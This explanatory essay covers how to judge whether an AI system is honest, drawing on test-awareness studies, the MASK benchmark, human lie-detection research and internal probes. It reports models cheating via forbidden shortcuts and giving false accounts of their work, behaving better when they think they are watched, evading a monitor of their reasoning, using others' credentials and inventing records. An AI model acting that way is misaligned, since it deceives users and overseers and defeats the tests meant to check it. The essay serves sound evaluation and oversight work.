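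In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that all six models they studied respected warnings less often in a safety test than in similar situations from real programming work. The difference ranged from 10 to 37 percentage points. The obvious worry is the opposite, that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

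A model's belief about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning itself for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test and real cases matched only roughly, and that six models is a small sample.

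A smaller experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did find better behaviour under observation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task that it could complete by taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

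peralice calls the result very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and used one task. The extra line may also have worked as a hint that the user cared about how the model did the task, and not just about the score. Either way, a judge who had tested Fable 5.2 only with that line would have expected much less cheating than occurred without it.

A model can also behave well for a reason that applies only in a test. *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's review of Google's safety report on that model, quotes reasoning in which Argon rejected a form of sabotage because the sabotage would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. That reason would not apply if Argon thought nobody would find out. thezvi also notes that Argon recognises tests much more often than Google's earlier models, but that the evidence on how this affects its behaviour is mixed.

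### Why people are poor lie detectors

People are not good at noticing dishonesty in conversation, even with other people, so a judge may not be able to fall back on conversation when tests are unreliable. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had to tell a stranger's lies from truths in real time, without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would usually give 50%. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

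The judges also mistook 39% of true statements for lies, so a verdict of "lie" had a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. If half of a person's statements were lies, that verdict would raise the probability that a particular statement was a lie from 50% to about 55%. Accuracy varied little between studies, so a few badly designed experiments do not explain the low average.

People around the world expect liars to fidget, avoid eye contact and struggle to speak. They also associate lying with seeming incompetent. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), which combined data from 153 samples, found a correlation of 0.59 between seeming incompetent and being judged deceptive. A language model can't fidget or avoid eye contact, and it writes fluently about almost anything, so it rarely shows the signs people associate with lying.

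The strain of lying may sometimes show in a person's voice or manner, but a model's tone depends on its training and instructions. A developer can make it sound hesitant or certain regardless of what it is saying. A short persona description made GPT-4.5 seem much more human, and a similar prompt could make a model seem more sincere.

Judges do better when they compare a system's account of its work with the work itself. When an automatic grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, peralice found the model's explanations of its solutions convincing and at first thought the grader was faulty. But the explanations were false. They gave numbers slightly different from the ones in the model's code, which anyone could see by comparing the two.

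### Separating lies from mistakes

The MASK benchmark counts a model as lying when what it says under pressure contradicts its answer to a neutral question. Ren and colleagues therefore first check that the model's neutral answers are consistent. They ask the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, add two related questions. If the answers conflict, they treat the model as having no belief on the matter, and so as unable to lie about it.

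Suppose the question is whether more than 5% of Americans were poor in 2020. The true figure was 11.4%, so the right answer is yes.

| Answer without pressure | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |

In the last row, the model tells the truth under pressure, but the benchmark counts this as a lie because it contradicts the answer the model gives without pressure. Accuracy here refers only to that answer without pressure.

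In early 2025, Ren and colleagues published lie rates ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. No model openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. Models soon scored much better on Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public ranking based on 500 unpublished examples. Claude Sonnet 4 avoided lying in 95.3% of cases when allowed to reason first, and the best model reached 96.3%. The forum post *Smarter models lie less* argues that more capable models now tend to lie less, the reverse of the pattern among 2025 models, though it says the correlation is not very strong.

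Those high scores measure how often a model avoids lying, not how often it openly says what it believes. Evasive answers and cases with no clear belief also count in the model's favour, and Scale Labs reports that these make up about 25% to 35% of responses. If they made up 30% of a model's answers, a score of 95% would mean it openly stated its belief only 65% of the time. The benchmark also ignores lies of omission, so an adviser could get a perfect score while leaving out every fact that hurt its case.

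Changes in scoring can greatly affect a model's measured dishonesty rate. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (November 2025) gave rates of 49% and 46% for two versions of that model, up from 43% for Grok 4. The later card for Grok 4.6 gives a rate of 1.9%, using a revised version of MASK that no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The revision is reasonable, since an actor who says "I am the king" is not lying. But the cards score different models under different rules, so readers can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from better behaviour.

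The most serious problem with the method is that the answer a model gives without pressure may not be what it believes. A model that told the same lie with and without pressure would count as honest but mistaken. Ren and colleagues have some evidence that this is unusual. When they removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had just lied, its replies agreed with the benchmark 83.6% of the time. But this check also relies on the model's own reports, so it would not expose a model that lied consistently.

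A better solution is to control what the model knows. In 27% of the examples on Scale Labs' list, the instructions privately give the model the relevant facts and then encourage it to tell the user something else. Because the facts are in the prompt, the judge does not have to ask what the model believes. For example, the city could give its AI a report stating that a pump had failed, tell it to reassure residents, and ask about the pump. This works only for facts the judge already has. The forum post also warns that a model clever enough to recognise the set-up could pretend to be honest.

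### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also look at a model's internal activity, the numbers it calculates while producing an answer. A common tool is a probe, a simple program that learns to distinguish the activity recorded during honest statements from that recorded during dishonest ones. Researchers hope that even a model that has learned to sound honest will still process lies differently from honest statements.

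In the Institute's trial, a probe detected deception across many tasks in one of the two underperforming models, and worked better than reading the answers or changing the prompts. But it also raised false alarms about honest models, partly because it reacted to double negatives. The team did not trust the probe enough to rely on it much, but would have made somewhat better predictions if it had. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models, including five from a practice round, and one team of investigators are too few to estimate an error rate.

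A judge needs to know a probe's error rate to tell how seriously to take its alarms. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 statements are lies, and a probe catches 90% of the lies but also flags 5% of the honest statements. It would flag 18 lies and 49 honest statements, so about three-quarters of its alarms would be false. The probe would still be useful, because a judge could find 18 of the 20 lies by checking only 67 statements. If it wrongly flagged 20% of the honest statements, the judge would have to check 214 statements to find the same 18 lies.

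Internal evidence can also show that a model has recognised a test without saying so. Anthropic had an investigator examine the internal activity behind each conversation in an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of conversations, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figure was 32% to 36% for three earlier models, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic hardly estimates whether recognising the test made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. A judge needs to know this, since Hsu and Arnesen's models did worse in a test and Fable 5.2 seems to have done better.

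Researchers can test whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising tests by suppressing the internal activity that represents being in one. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, it became more deceptive. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, although interfering with a model's activity can also have side effects.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is easier to read than internal activity, but it is not always reliable. According to thezvi, when Gemini 4 Argon had a motive to evade a monitor that read its reasoning, it often could, but doing so made it worse at hard tasks. Written reasoning may therefore be more trustworthy on problems the model could not solve without it.

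### What a clean result allows a judge to say

Suppose the city's staff test their AI in 300 varied situations that reward lying, and it does not lie in any of them. If it lied in 1% of such situations, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without lying. The staff can be fairly confident that it lies less than 1% of the time in situations like these, provided their test would have caught a lie. The calculation does not cover different kinds of situations, or ones in which the AI thinks nobody is checking.

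A test that finds no problems is stronger evidence of good behaviour if the testers were free to search for failures. OpenAI gives AI auditors a large amount of computing power to search for bad behaviour in its models. According to Infobae, the auditors have found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks and inventing records without telling the user. A fixed list of questions might not have revealed either behaviour.

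Developers' summaries can sound more definite than the evidence behind them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". Readers should take this to mean that Anthropic's tests found none. The city's staff should likewise report that they found no dishonesty under the conditions they tested, and list what the AI knew, what it stood to gain by lying, and whether it showed any sign of recognising the test.
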